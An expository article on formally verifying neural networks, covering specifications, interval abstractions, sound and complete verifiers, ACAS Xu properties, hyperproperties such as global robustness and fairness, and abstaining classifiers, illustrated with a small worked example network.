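# Formal specifications for neural networks and the abstractions they rest on

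## The basic notions of specification and abstraction

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove that a system meets a requirement. A proof covers every case the requirement mentions, not just the cases somebody thought to test. Chip designers use formal verification routinely, and software engineers use it to look for bugs and security holes. Over roughly the last fifteen years, researchers have applied these methods to neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognition and machine translation.

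Alan Turing did early work on both program verification and neural networks. In 1948 he described "unorganized machines", a simple forerunner of today's networks. In 1949 he proved that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. He split the program into single instructions, proved a small fact about each, and combined the facts. Albarghouthi (2021) recounts this history in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* and observes that proofs about programs, and now about networks, still follow Turing's pattern.

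A proof about a neural network requires a *specification*, which is a mathematical statement of what the network is allowed to do. It usually also requires an *abstraction*, which is a simpler object that replaces the network to make the reasoning easier.

### What a network computes

A feed-forward network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by constants called *weights*, adds the results together with another constant called a *bias*, and applies a simple nonlinear function, the *activation*, to each sum. A layer with weight matrix $A$, bias vector $b$ and activation $f$ turns $x$ into $f(Ax + b)$. The output of one layer is the input of the next. Training sets the weights and biases, and a verifier then treats them as fixed. Each number a layer produces is the output of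 a *unit*, and the units between the input and the output are *hidden*.

The most common activation in the networks that verifiers handle is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(z, 0)$. It leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit with a positive output is *active*. Without activations, the layers would reduce to a single linear formula. ReLUs make the network piecewise linear, which means that the inputs divide into regions and the network follows one linear formula in each.

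A classification network outputs one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. A formal definition must also account for ties. Albarghouthi assumes that they never happen, while Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, awards a tie to the lowest-numbered class.

Bollig also gives a pair of networks that show why anyone would want proofs about such simple arithmetic. Both have two inputs, three hidden ReLUs and one output. In one of them every weight is 0, 1 or −1, and the output is

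$$\max(x_1 - x_2, 0) + \max(x_2, 0) - \max(-x_2, 0).$$

The last two terms always add up to $x_2$, so this network computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The other network has the same shape but weights like 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 on the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9), and 92.79 on (4, 93). It seems to approximate the maximum, but three evaluations cannot establish how large the error gets on other inputs. Trained networks look like this second one, but with millions of weights or more.

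A still smaller network is enough to show the main difficulty of verification. It has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(x, 0), \qquad h_2 = \max(-x, 0), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

For $x = 0.6$ the hidden units are 0.6 and 0, and for $x = -0.6$ they are 0 and 0.6. The output is 0.6 in both cases. The network computes the absolute value $|x|$, and its outputs fill the interval from 0 to 1.

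### The verification question

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) sets out the standard form of a verification problem. Given a model $S$ of the system, a model $E$ of its environment, and a property $\varphi$, a verifier must determine whether $S$, operating in $E$, satisfies $\varphi$. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) writes this as $S \parallel E \models \varphi$. If $S$ does not satisfy $\varphi$, the verifier typically supplies a *counterexample*, a run that violates the property.

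Older textbook formulations often leave $E$ out and ask only whether a model satisfies a property. As *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains, writing the environment down separately makes the assumptions about it explicit. For a device driver, $E$ might be a model of the operating system. The scheme fits problems of very different sizes:

| Problem | System $S$ | Environment $E$ | Specification $\varphi$ |
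|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | The car, with its camera, recognition network and brake controller | Other road users, objects and the driver | The moving car keeps a safe distance from everything on the road |
| Image classifier under attack | The network alone | An adversary who may alter the image within set limits | The predicted class does not change |
| The example network | $y = h_1 + h_2$ | Any $x$ from −1 to 1 | $y$ is at most 1.5 |

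The braking problem comes from a later version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. Dreossi and colleagues introduced the treatment of an attacker as the environment. An image-recognition network can be part or all of $S$, depending on where the engineer draws the boundary.

A specification, then, is a mathematical statement of which behaviours of the system are acceptable. It need not describe the whole task. A broken network that always returned 0 would also satisfy "$y$ is at most 1.5". Albarghouthi writes specifications as a condition on the inputs, a run of the network, and a condition on the outputs:

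$$\{-1 \le x \le 1\} \quad y \leftarrow f(x) \quad \{y \le 1.5\}$$

For every $x$ that meets the condition on the left, the condition on the right must hold after the run. The left-hand condition corresponds to $E$. The problem is hard because the specification must hold for every such $x$. The interval contains infinitely many inputs, so no finite number of good runs proves the specification, though one bad input refutes it.

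None of this has a definite meaning until someone fixes the *semantics*, the mathematical object that a model file or a formula denotes. For the example network, the obvious choice is a function from real numbers to real numbers. The choice is less settled for networks in general. ONNX, a widely used file format for exchanging trained networks, has no formal semantics. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the new version of a standard language for writing queries to network verifiers, works around this with a *network theory*, an interface listing the minimum syntax and meaning that any model format must supply. The standard defines the meaning of a query relative to that interface, so the query is exact even though the standard leaves open which mathematical object the network is.

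### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and *complete* if the verifier returns "true" whenever the property holds. It is easy to meet only one of these definitions, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete.

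Soundness also depends on the semantics. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that the soundness of existing verifiers holds only for an idealised network that computes with full precision, while the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds.

For the example network, a sound and complete method needs to check only two cases. If $x \ge 0$, then $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = 0$, so $y = x$, which is at most 1. If $x < 0$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = -x$, so $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. In both cases, $y$ is below 1.5.

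Exact verification is hard to scale because each ReLU is either active or not, so a network with $n$ of them has up to $2^n$ combinations. For 300 ReLUs, this limit already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good solvers avoid listing every combination. For instance, if the permitted inputs force a ReLU to stay active, the solver can treat it as a linear step and skip the inactive case. But the underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm stays fast on every instance as networks grow. In 2021 Albarghouthi estimated that exact methods could handle around a hundred thousand ReLUs, which was already small compared with the leading networks of the time.

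### Proving with an enclosure

A network $f$ maps a set $X$ of inputs to a set $f(X)$ of outputs. The specification holds exactly when $f(X)$ lies inside the set of acceptable outputs. Computing $f(X)$ exactly is as hard as the original problem, so verifiers usually compute a larger set with a simple shape that is certain to contain it. If the larger set lies inside the set of acceptable outputs, so does $f(X)$, which proves the specification. An abstraction of this kind is called an *enclosure*, or over-approximation.

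Intervals are the simplest enclosures. The verifier stores only a lowest and a highest possible value for each unit. Albarghouthi gives the rules. For a weighted sum, find the smallest and largest value of each term and add them up. For a function that never decreases, such as the ReLU, apply the function to both ends of the interval. Each rule covers everything the operation could produce, and so does any chain of them. On the example network the calculation runs as follows:

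1. The input $x$ lies in [−1, 1], and therefore so does $-x$.
2. Applying the ReLU to both ends puts $h_1$ in [0, 1] and $h_2$ in [0, 1].
3. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends puts $y$ in [0, 2].

The true range is [0, 1]. Since 2 is greater than 1.5, the verifier cannot prove that $y$ is at most 1.5, although it is.

The bounds on the hidden units are exact, since $h_1$ and $h_2$ each take every value from 0 to 1 as $x$ varies. The error comes from adding the two intervals, which treats every combination of $h_1$ and $h_2$ in a square as possible. The network reaches only the two edges of that square where $h_1 = 0$ or $h_2 = 0$, because the two units are never active together, and the separate intervals lose this fact. An output of 2 would require both units to equal 1, and therefore $x$ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

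Albarghouthi calls intervals *non-relational* because they bound each quantity separately and don't record how quantities vary together. In his example, a network that adds $x$ to $-x$ always returns 0, but for $x$ between 0 and 1 the interval rules give [−1, 1]. Tighter enclosures keep some of these relations but require more computation.

### Why an enclosure does not refute

The property "$y$ is at most 1.5" is true and "$y$ is at most 0.5" is false, but the interval [0, 2] extends past both limits, so a verifier that has only the interval must return "unknown" for both. Refuting the second property takes an actual input, such as $x = 0.8$, for which the network outputs 0.8. No input refutes the first, because the output of 2 that seems to violate it is *spurious*, meaning that the abstraction includes it but the network never produces it.

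The one exception is when the enclosure misses the acceptable region altogether, as it does for "$y$ is at least 3". Every input is then a counterexample, so the property is false. But failures that matter usually affect only some inputs. A single enclosure then overlaps both the acceptable and unacceptable regions, and we cannot tell from it whether the property holds. In this sense, as Albarghouthi puts it, over-approximating means giving up on counterexamples.

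An enclosure around the environment, rather than the network, can also cause false alarms. Suppose the real inputs stay between −1 and 1, but a cautious engineer allows $x$ to range from −2 to 2. The verifier can then report $x = 2$ with output 2. The network does produce that output, but the input never occurs, so the alarm is false. Seshia and colleagues note that device-driver verifiers have long used broad environment models like this one. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they expect such a model to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

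Assuming too narrow a range is worse. If the engineer assumes [−1, 1] and the input 1.7 occurs in use, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to that input, and nothing warns of this. Seshia and colleagues therefore propose looking for assumptions that the system can check while it runs. For the example network, that would mean testing whether $x$ lies between −1 and 1 before relying on the bound for $y$.

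### Three separate choices

Behind the single word "verified" stand three decisions, and an engineer can change any one of them while leaving the others alone.

One basic notion is the language in which a property is stated. If the language cannot express a requirement, the engineer ends up proving a different one. Bollig's language consists of linear inequalities over the real numbers, the usual logical connectives and quantifiers, and a formula stating that network $\mathcal{N}$ maps given inputs to given outputs. It can express that $y$ is at most 1.5, that a network computes the maximum of its inputs, or that two networks always predict the same class. Other properties need particular features. "The output is the same for $x$ and $-x$" requires two runs of the network in one formula, and "$h_1$ and $h_2$ are never both positive" requires names for the hidden units. *VNN-LIB 2.0* supports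 both features.

Another is the object the network is taken to be. It may be a function on real numbers, a function on the finitely many numbers a processor can store, or, when the inputs are random, a probability distribution over outputs. For the example network, the first two coincide on every input the processor can store, because flipping a sign, comparing with zero and adding zero involve no rounding. They do not always coincide for Bollig's rough maximum, because a binary processor cannot store the weight 0.33 exactly. A property proved of the real-number function can then be false of the program that runs.

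The last is the information the abstraction keeps. The property language can express "$h_1$ or $h_2$ is zero", but a verifier that keeps only intervals must still allow for both units being 1, so it cannot prove the statement. Keeping more information would let it prove both the statement and the bound of 1.5, without any change to the specification or the semantics. This is the mildest way verification can go wrong, because the verifier returns "unknown" rather than a false assurance.

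## Why it is hard to say what a network should do

A better abstraction helps only when there is a property to prove. The example network came with one, "$y$ is at most 1.5", but for most trained networks, finding the property is itself hard.

Bollig takes a classifier for pictures of animals. It is presumably correct when it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats. To prove that, somebody would have to write down, in mathematics, which pictures show a dog, and anyone able to do so would probably not need the network. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, make the same argument about road signs. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, call it a "chicken-egg problem". In steps, the argument goes:

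1. People train networks for tasks that they can illustrate with examples but cannot define.
2. A full definition of such a task would itself be a program that performs it.
3. So a full specification is unavailable where a network is most useful.

### Tasks that do have a definition

Step 1 has exceptions. Bollig's networks for the larger of two numbers have a complete specification: $y$ is at least $x_1$, at least $x_2$, and equal to one of them. The network with the untidy weights violates it, since its output is off by 0.21 on the inputs (4, 93). *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, mentions networks that learn to sort lists or process strings. The complete specifications used in ordinary program verification apply to those too.

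A network may also have to imitate an older one. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists the equivalence of two networks among the properties that verifiers handle. In that case the older network is the whole specification, so the new one must reproduce its mistakes too.

But few people use neural networks to sort lists. The 2018 survey says that networks have had their biggest impact in perception, meaning vision, speech and language, and calls a formal specification of such tasks "very hard, if not impossible". An earlier paper, Seshia and colleagues' *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, made a slightly stronger claim about tasks that involve some version of the Turing test, where a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. So step 1 is false as a universal claim but roughly right about the cases people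 care about.

### When a definition is also a program

Step 2 is weaker than it looks because a definition doesn't always give you a usable program. For example, a definition of sorting requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same items as the input. You can use this to check an answer, but it doesn't tell you how to produce one. You could turn it into a sorting program by trying every possible order, but 20 items have about 2.4 quintillion orders.

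Step 2 does hold for a classifier. If a test could decide whether a given label is right for a given picture, and there were ten possible labels, running the test at most ten times would find the right one. The test is therefore already a classifier. The two tasks differ in the number of possible answers.

A trained ReLU network is itself a very long formula made of linear pieces, and Bollig's specification language can express it. So in a sense, thousands of formulas for "this picture shows a dog" already exist. But nobody has one that a person can read and confirm to be right, and a richer specification language would not supply that confirmation.

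### The stop sign

Xie and colleagues imagine a network $f$ that receives pictures from a car's front camera and outputs one of four commands: left, right, accelerate or decelerate. The car has to slow down as soon as a stop sign appears. In Albarghouthi's notation, this becomes

$$\{x \text{ shows a stop sign}\} \quad y \leftarrow f(x) \quad \{y = \text{decelerate}\}$$

The condition on the right is easy to specify, since it only requires the score for "decelerate" to be higher than the other three. The condition on the left has to be written as a constraint on pixel values, because pixels are the network's only input.

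An engineer might start from one photograph and define a stop sign as a patch of red pixels in the middle. That definition misses a sign further to the left or at dusk, and wrongly includes a red van. Listing the cases one by one quickly becomes impractical. In a picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, a sign 20 pixels wide can sit in 81 × 81 = 6,561 positions. Twenty sizes and twenty viewing angles bring the total to roughly two million cases, not counting differences in shade, dirt or overhanging branches. If the engineer did finish the list, comparing new pictures against it would be a way of detecting stop signs, as expected from step 2.

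Xie and colleagues conclude from experience, without a proof, that formalising the property this way is extremely difficult, if not impossible. They instead train a second network to recognise stop signs and use its output in the formula.

In the conference talk *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) raises the same difficulty by asking, "How do you specify 'a car'?" He also lists two mismatches as difficulties, one between yes-or-no and graded properties and the other between data and formulas.

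### Properties that leave the task undefined

The circularity argument concerns *full* specifications. The standard reply, which Bollig also gives, is that many useful properties can be stated without defining the task. "The loan decision does not depend on the applicant's sex" needs no theory of who deserves a loan. The engineers who designed ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, wrote such properties for its network. One requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This rules out one bad answer but does not specify which of the other four advisories the network should give.

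The 2018 survey classifies such properties by their meaning and by how many runs of the system are needed to expose a violation. A single run can violate a *trace property*, but showing that a *hyperproperty* is violated requires comparing two or more runs.

| Kind of property | Example | Runs needed to show a violation |
|---|---|---|
| System-level | A moving car keeps its distance from every object | Usually one |
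| Input-output robustness | A small change to a picture does not change its label | One around a fixed picture, two in general |
| Input-output relation | No "clear of conflict" when an intruder approaches head-on | One |
| Semantic invariance | Moving a car within the picture does not change the answer "car" | Two |
| Monotonicity | A higher income, all else equal, never loses an applicant the loan | Two |
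| Fairness | The approval rate is the same for men and women | Many, for a rate |
| Distributional assumption | Inputs in use follow the same distribution as the training data | Many |
| Coverage | A set of tests activates every hidden unit | Many, for a whole set of tests |
| Temporal | A variable that crosses a threshold soon falls back below it | Usually one |
| Learning algorithm | The training program computes its gradients correctly | Usually one |

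The survey doesn't treat these as strictly separate categories. It also includes several definitions of fairness, one of which compares a decision with the decision in a counterfactual world where the applicant's protected attribute is different.

A useless network can still satisfy a specification, as the broken one that always returned 0 did. A network that rejects every loan application is robust, monotone and fair by all the definitions in the table.

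Another reply is to specify the whole system and leave the network alone. Towards the start of this debate, in 2016, Seshia and colleagues suggested that a formal specification of the learned component may be unnecessary. For automatic braking, the 2018 survey writes

$$\mathbf{G}\,[\text{car moving} \Rightarrow \text{dist}(\text{car}, \text{object}) > \Delta]$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\Delta$ is the minimum safe distance. Nothing here requires a definition of a pedestrian in pixels. But the distance is a distance on the road, so a proof needs a model of the road, the car and the camera. The survey's authors can derive constraints on the network's inputs from the formula, and they concede that these only guide the search for counterexamples. They do not amount to a specification of the network. I­n effect, the system-level approach moves the hard part from the specification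 into the environment model.

### Yes-or-no properties and graded ones

A yes-or-no property treats all violations alike. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates the problem with a vision system that may be allowed to mistake a dog for a cat, but not a tree for another car. In Seshia's talk, the braking system's image-recognition network made one misclassification that did not matter and another that was a hazard. Both errors violate the property "the label is always correct", which doesn't distinguish between them.

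Machine learning usually works with scores. In a standard exercise, a program balances a pole on a cart and earns one point for each step the pole stays upright. A run of 180 steps beats a run of 150, but no threshold separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones. Training needs a quantity like this because it improves the program a little at a time.

Proofs about components are easier to combine when each component either meets its specification or doesn't. If a brake controller is safe whenever its distance estimate is within one metre of the true distance, and the estimate is always that accurate, then the controller is safe. This would not follow if the controller and the estimator each scored 0.9 against their specifications.

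A specification can combine a yes-or-no property with a measure of degree, and Seshia recommends languages that allow this. The braking formula already contains such a measure, the smallest value of $\text{dist} - \Delta$ while the car moves. If this number is positive, the car satisfied the formula, and a margin of five metres is better than one of five centimetres. The 2019 paper does something similar with a program that adds up handwritten digits. Reading a 3 as a 4 makes the sum wrong by 1, while reading it as a 9 makes it wrong by 6. A limit on the error in the sum is still a yes-or-no property, but it allows small mistakes and rules out large ones.

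### What the data leave open

If the task is known only through examples, why not let the examples be the specification? The trouble is that a finite list of examples is compatible with wildly different networks. Suppose the training data for the example network are the inputs −1, 0 and 1, with outputs 1, 0 and 1. The network that computes $|x|$ fits them perfectly. So does this one:

$$g(x) = |x| + 50\,[\max(x - 0.4, 0) - 2\max(x - 0.5, 0) + \max(x - 0.6, 0)]$$

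The bracket is zero everywhere except between 0.4 and 0.6, where it rises to a narrow peak. The output is 0.4 at $x = 0.4$ and 5.5 at $x = 0.5$. Both networks have zero error on the data, but only one keeps $y$ below 1.5. Adding more samples does not solve the problem, because a thinner spike can always fit between two neighbouring samples.

This is why Cordeiro and colleagues say that networks cannot learn robustness from data alone. Robustness is a claim about all the inputs near a data point, and nearly all of those are missing from the data set. Somebody has to add the rule that nearby inputs should get similar outputs, and decide how near and how similar. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately distorted examples to the training set, already relies on such a rule when it gives them the labels of the original examples.

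Most verification work takes each labelled example and tries to prove that the label stays the same in a small neighbourhood around it. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls this an "overfitted specification" because it covers only the neighbourhoods of known examples. For one type of head-on encounter in ACAS Xu, Geng and colleagues found that neighbourhoods around three reference points covered 4.23% of the region that belongs to the advisory "weak left".

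Both papers propose *activation patterns* instead. A pattern specifies whether each hidden ReLU is active or inactive, and it can leave some unspecified. In the example network, the pattern "$h_1$ active, $h_2$ inactive" includes every positive $x$, however far from any sample. In the ACAS Xu encounter, a pattern learned from the whole region, with unneeded units removed, covered 32.43% of that region.

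That is a large gain, but the pattern comes from the network under test. A successful proof shows that the network gives the same label to every input with that pattern. If the network has learned the wrong boundary between "weak left" and "strong left", the pattern can follow that boundary too. *AutoSpec* (2024) also generates specifications from data with little human effort. It reports better results than expert-written specifications in four domains. Whether a generated specification matches what people wanted still depends on the data and on whoever judges the result.

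### From the intended property to the running code

Even a good property can be lost at several points between specification and deployment. Cordeiro and colleagues describe training and verification as two parallel pipelines with no guaranteed link between them. What the engineer intended, what the training rewarded, what the verifier proved, and what the deployed code does should all agree.

The gap between intention and formula comes from encoding. People think in terms of speeds, switches and road users, but the network receives a list of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues write the complete program as $s(u \circ f \circ e)$, where $e$ encodes a real object as numbers, $f$ is the network, $u$ decodes its output, and $s$ is the surrounding software. A proof about the whole program then has three parts:

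- The network $f$ satisfies a property of numbers, $\Xi$.
- Any network that satisfies $\Xi$ also satisfies a property of real objects, $\Phi$, once it has the encoder and decoder around it.
- Any component that satisfies $\Phi$ makes the whole program satisfy the intended property, $\Psi$.

A network verifier proves only the statement about $f$. The other two are often left to an engineer's good sense.

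An input that means "no" or "yes" might be stored as 0 or 1. The exact constraint is "$x = 0$ or $x = 1$", but each "or" makes verification take much more computation, so engineers usually write $0 \le x \le 1$. This formula also covers inputs such as 0.97, which have no meaning. Like any input range that is too wide, it produces false alarms.

Training introduces another gap, between the property and what the network is trained to do. One common method translates a formula into a *loss*, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. For "$y$ is at most 1.5", the loss could be the amount by which $y$ exceeds 1.5, averaged over the samples. The spiky network $g$ has a loss of zero on its three samples but still violates the property. Cordeiro and colleagues report that researchers have found mismatches between training and verification objectives even for simple robustness properties.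 They would like engineers to write the property once, in one language, and have a compiler produce the versions used for training and verification.

The last gap is between the network that is verified and the one that runs. Verifiers usually read an ONNX file, which may be a conversion of the original program, and nothing translates the guarantee back to that program. Rounding, parallel execution and automatic optimisations can also change the results. One group cited by Cordeiro and colleagues found a 6% difference in accuracy across a complete image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing.

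Cordeiro and colleagues complained that the query language VNN-LIB could refer to only one network at a time, could not refer to hidden units, and needed a couple of thousand lines to express a one-line definition of robustness. *VNN-LIB 2.0* lifts some of these limits, but a precise query can still specify the wrong property.

### Missing, wrong and uncheckable formulas

When people say that a network "cannot be verified", they may mean any of three problems, and the remedies have little in common.

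Sometimes no formula is available for the desired behavior, as when a stop sign must be defined in terms of pixels. A faster verifier does not solve this problem. It is tempting to prove a related property instead, such as robustness around a few hundred photographs of stop signs, and then to describe the car as verified.

Sometimes the formula for what a network should do is wrong. Given a perfect stop-sign detector, the rule "if the picture shows a stop sign, decelerate" has an exact meaning, but a car that obeys it will stop and stay stopped for as long as the sign is in view. The intended rule was to stop and then drive on when the way is clear, which requires memory of what the car has already done. This mistake is easy to make, and the verifier would still return "true" for a network that obeys the faulty rule.

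Sometimes a formula expresses the intended property, but no verifier can settle it in reasonable time. Geng and colleagues estimated activation patterns for VGG-19, an image classifier, and could state exactly what they wanted to prove about them, but proving it was impractical with the available tools. Most verification research addresses this problem.

Simplifying a specification for a verifier can make it less accurate. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, the exact constraint allows $2^{20}$ combinations, a little over a million. Replacing them with 20 intervals gives the verifier a simpler formula, but a slightly wrong one, because the intervals also allow values between yes and no.

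## Properties stated over inputs and outputs

Properties that leave the task undefined can be stated using only the network's numerical inputs and outputs. Let $f(x)$ be the list of scores that the network computes from $x$, and let $F(x)$ be the class it predicts. Papers use different measures of the distance $\lVert x - x' \rVert$ between two inputs. If every pixel of a 28 by 28 image changes by 0.1, the distance is 0.1 when measured as the largest single change, 2.8 as Euclidean length, and 78.4 as the sum of the absolute changes. A claim of robustness "up to 0.1" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the distance measure.

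### Rules about a single run

The field's oldest benchmark comes from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. Its developers used a large lookup table of advice, which neural networks can replace. *Reluplex* (2017) explains that each network takes the distance $\rho$ and angle $\theta$ to the intruder, the intruder's heading $\psi$ and the speeds of both aircraft. The network returns a score for each of five advisories, and the advisory with the *lowest* score is chosen.

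The rule against advising "clear of conflict" in a head-on approach is Property 3 of the benchmark. *SpecRepair* (2021) lists the numbers behind it, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. If

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800, \quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06, \quad \psi \ge 3.10, \quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980, \quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960,$$

then $y_1 > \min(y_2, y_3, y_4, y_5)$, where $y_1$ is the score for "clear of conflict". So "directly ahead" means within about 3.4 degrees of the nose, and an intruder 2,000 feet away falls outside the rule altogether.

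Not all 45 ACAS Xu networks satisfy Property 3. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports violations on networks 1,7 and 1,8, and its algorithm found each in a hundredth of a second. Proofs for two other networks took 20 and 32 seconds. The list in *SpecRepair* applies Property 3 to every network except 1,7, 1,8 and 1,9, so both violations are on networks that the specification exempts. A claim that "ACAS Xu satisfies Property 3" may therefore not include all 45 networks.

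*Local robustness* also needs only one run. A network is locally robust at a fixed input $\hat{x}$ if

$$\forall x: \quad \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(\hat{x}).$$

The formula contains two inputs, but $\hat{x}$ is a known photograph or measurement, so the verifier can compute its class once and treat it as a constant. We can turn the example network into a classifier with two scores, $|x|$ for "large" and $1 - |x|$ for "small". It predicts "large" whenever $|x|$ exceeds 0.5. At $\hat{x} = 0.8$ this classifier is locally robust for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ but not for $\varepsilon = 0.35$, because the input 0.45 is within 0.35 of $\hat{x}$ and is classified as "small".

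### Properties that compare runs

Local robustness guarantees nothing about inputs far from every chosen reference point $\hat{x}$. *Global robustness* removes the fixed reference point and requires any two nearby inputs to get the same class. A violation therefore requires two runs, such as one that classifies 0.51 as large and another that classifies 0.49 as small.

This makes global robustness a *hyperproperty*. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, define one by a set of permitted input tuples and a set of acceptable outputs, where what counts as acceptable may depend on the inputs. Several familiar requirements have this form:

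| Property | Formula, for all inputs named in it | Copies of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output rule | $P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$ | 1 |
| Local robustness at $\hat{x}$ | $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert \le \varepsilon \Rightarrow F(x) = F(\hat{x})$ | 1 |
| Global robustness | $\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \varepsilon \Rightarrow F(x) = F(x')$ | 2 |
| Lipschitz bound $K$ | $\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \le K \lVert x - x' \rVert$ | 2 |
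| Monotonicity in input $i$ | $x_i \le x'_i$ and all other inputs equal $\Rightarrow f_j(x) \le f_j(x')$ | 2 |
| Individual fairness | $x$ and $x'$ differ only in the sensitive attribute $\Rightarrow F(x) = F(x')$ | 2, or one per attribute value |

The *Lipschitz bound* limits how steep the network can be. The example network $|x|$ has a bound of 1. The network with the hidden spike, which fitted the same three samples, has slope 51 between 0.4 and 0.5. A Lipschitz bound limits how far the function can move between samples. Any function that passes through (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) with a Lipschitz bound of $K = 1$ must be $|x|$. With $K = 2$ it can differ from $|x|$, but for positive $x$ it cannot exceed either $2x$ or $3 - 2x$, so it never exceeds 1.5. The three samples and a Lipschitz bound of 2 would therefore prove the property from the first section.

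*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that applying the bound to all pairs of inputs is equivalent to applying it only to pairs within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Two distant inputs can be joined by a chain of short steps, and the changes along the chain add up to at most $K$ times the full distance.

Such formulas are easy to get wrong, and monotonicity is an example. Boetius and Leue's formula assumes only that input $i$ does not decrease between the two runs, and leaves all other inputs free to change. Suppose input $i$ is income, and two applicants have the same income but differ in everything else. The formula then applies in both directions, so their scores must be equal. A network can therefore satisfy the formula only if its score depends on income alone. Adding the condition that all other inputs are equal restores the intended meaning.

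For individual fairness, Boetius and Leue use one copy of the network for each value of the sensitive attribute. *CertiFair* (2022) uses two copies and searches over pairs. Both work, because the decisions for all values are the same exactly when every two of them are. Boetius and Leue consider this kind of fairness too simple. A bank can satisfy it by withholding the attribute from the network, even if postcode or occupation reveals it.

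A verifier built for single runs can check all of these properties once they are reformulated. The usual method, *self-composition*, places copies of the network side by side and treats them as one larger network. Boetius and Leue then attach a small hand-built network at each end. The one at the input generates only the permitted input tuples, and the one at the output computes a number that is non-negative exactly when the outputs are acceptable. The hyperproperty thus becomes the ordinary property "the output is at least 0". For a Lipschitz bound, the number is $K \lVert x - x' \rVert - \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert$.

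Using two copies of a network makes the verification problem larger. For an ACAS Xu network, it doubles the number of ReLUs from 300 to 600, which squares the maximum number of on-off combinations. In 2017, researchers found that the verifiers of the day could not handle global robustness. Later specialised methods could handle it on some networks. Boetius and Leue left testing their general scheme to future work.

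### Why strict global robustness fails

Global robustness, in the strict form given in the table, is nearly useless. Suppose a classifier puts inputs $a$ and $b$ in different classes, and every point on the line between them is a possible input. We can divide the line into steps no longer than $\varepsilon$. Since $a$ and $b$ have different classes, the class must change across at least one step. The two ends of that step are within $\varepsilon$ of each other but have different classes, which violates the property.

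The argument works for every positive $\varepsilon$. It also works for any connected input space, since the chain of short steps need not be straight. No matter how it is trained, a classifier on such a space satisfies strict global robustness only if it gives every input the same class.

A network can avoid this problem if two classes may share the top score. It can then keep both scores at exactly one half across a whole strip between the classes, where either label is acceptable. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* constructs such a function and calls functions of this kind "very artificial". Bollig's rule prevents this by assigning every tie to the lowest-numbered class.

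A classifier can also avoid this problem if its input space has gaps. An attribute whose only values are "owner" and "tenant" has nothing in between, so the classifier can switch class there without putting two close inputs in different classes. A useful network can therefore satisfy strict individual fairness. But it can't satisfy the definitions that also let the other attributes differ slightly. Under those definitions, a chain of applicants can alternate between two values of the sensitive attribute while their incomes rise in small steps. Each applicant must get the same class as the next, which forces everyone into one class.

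### Repairs and what they give up

One repair lets the network abstain. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an extra class $\bot$, meaning "no prediction", and require only that

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(x') \;\text{ or }\; F(x) = \bot \;\text{ or }\; F(x') = \bot.$$

The boundary between two classes then becomes a strip where the network declines to answer, and no short step can cross it.

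Leino and colleagues build the strip from Lipschitz bounds. Let $j$ be the winning class, and let $K_i$ be a bound on how fast score $i$ can change. The score for abstaining is

$$y_\bot = \max_{i \ne j}\,\bigl(y_i + (K_i + K_j)\,\varepsilon\bigr),$$

which is what the strongest rival could reach, relative to the winner, if the input moved by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction. In the large-or-small classifier both bounds are 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $x = 0.7$, "large" scores 0.7 and abstaining scores $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$, so the answer is "large". At $x = 0.55$ abstaining wins by 0.65 to 0.55. The classifier abstains for every $|x|$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and inputs less than 0.2 apart never receive opposite labels.

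A network that always abstains satisfies the formula, so a proof of global robustness means little without a figure for how often the network answers correctly. Leino and colleagues set a record in 2021 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but only 63% of images were both correctly labelled and certified at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Loose Lipschitz bounds lead to more abstentions because they make the strip where the network abstains wider than it needs to be. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) finds a similar trade-off for another abstaining classifier, where a stricter threshold improves robustness but produces more "don't know" answers.

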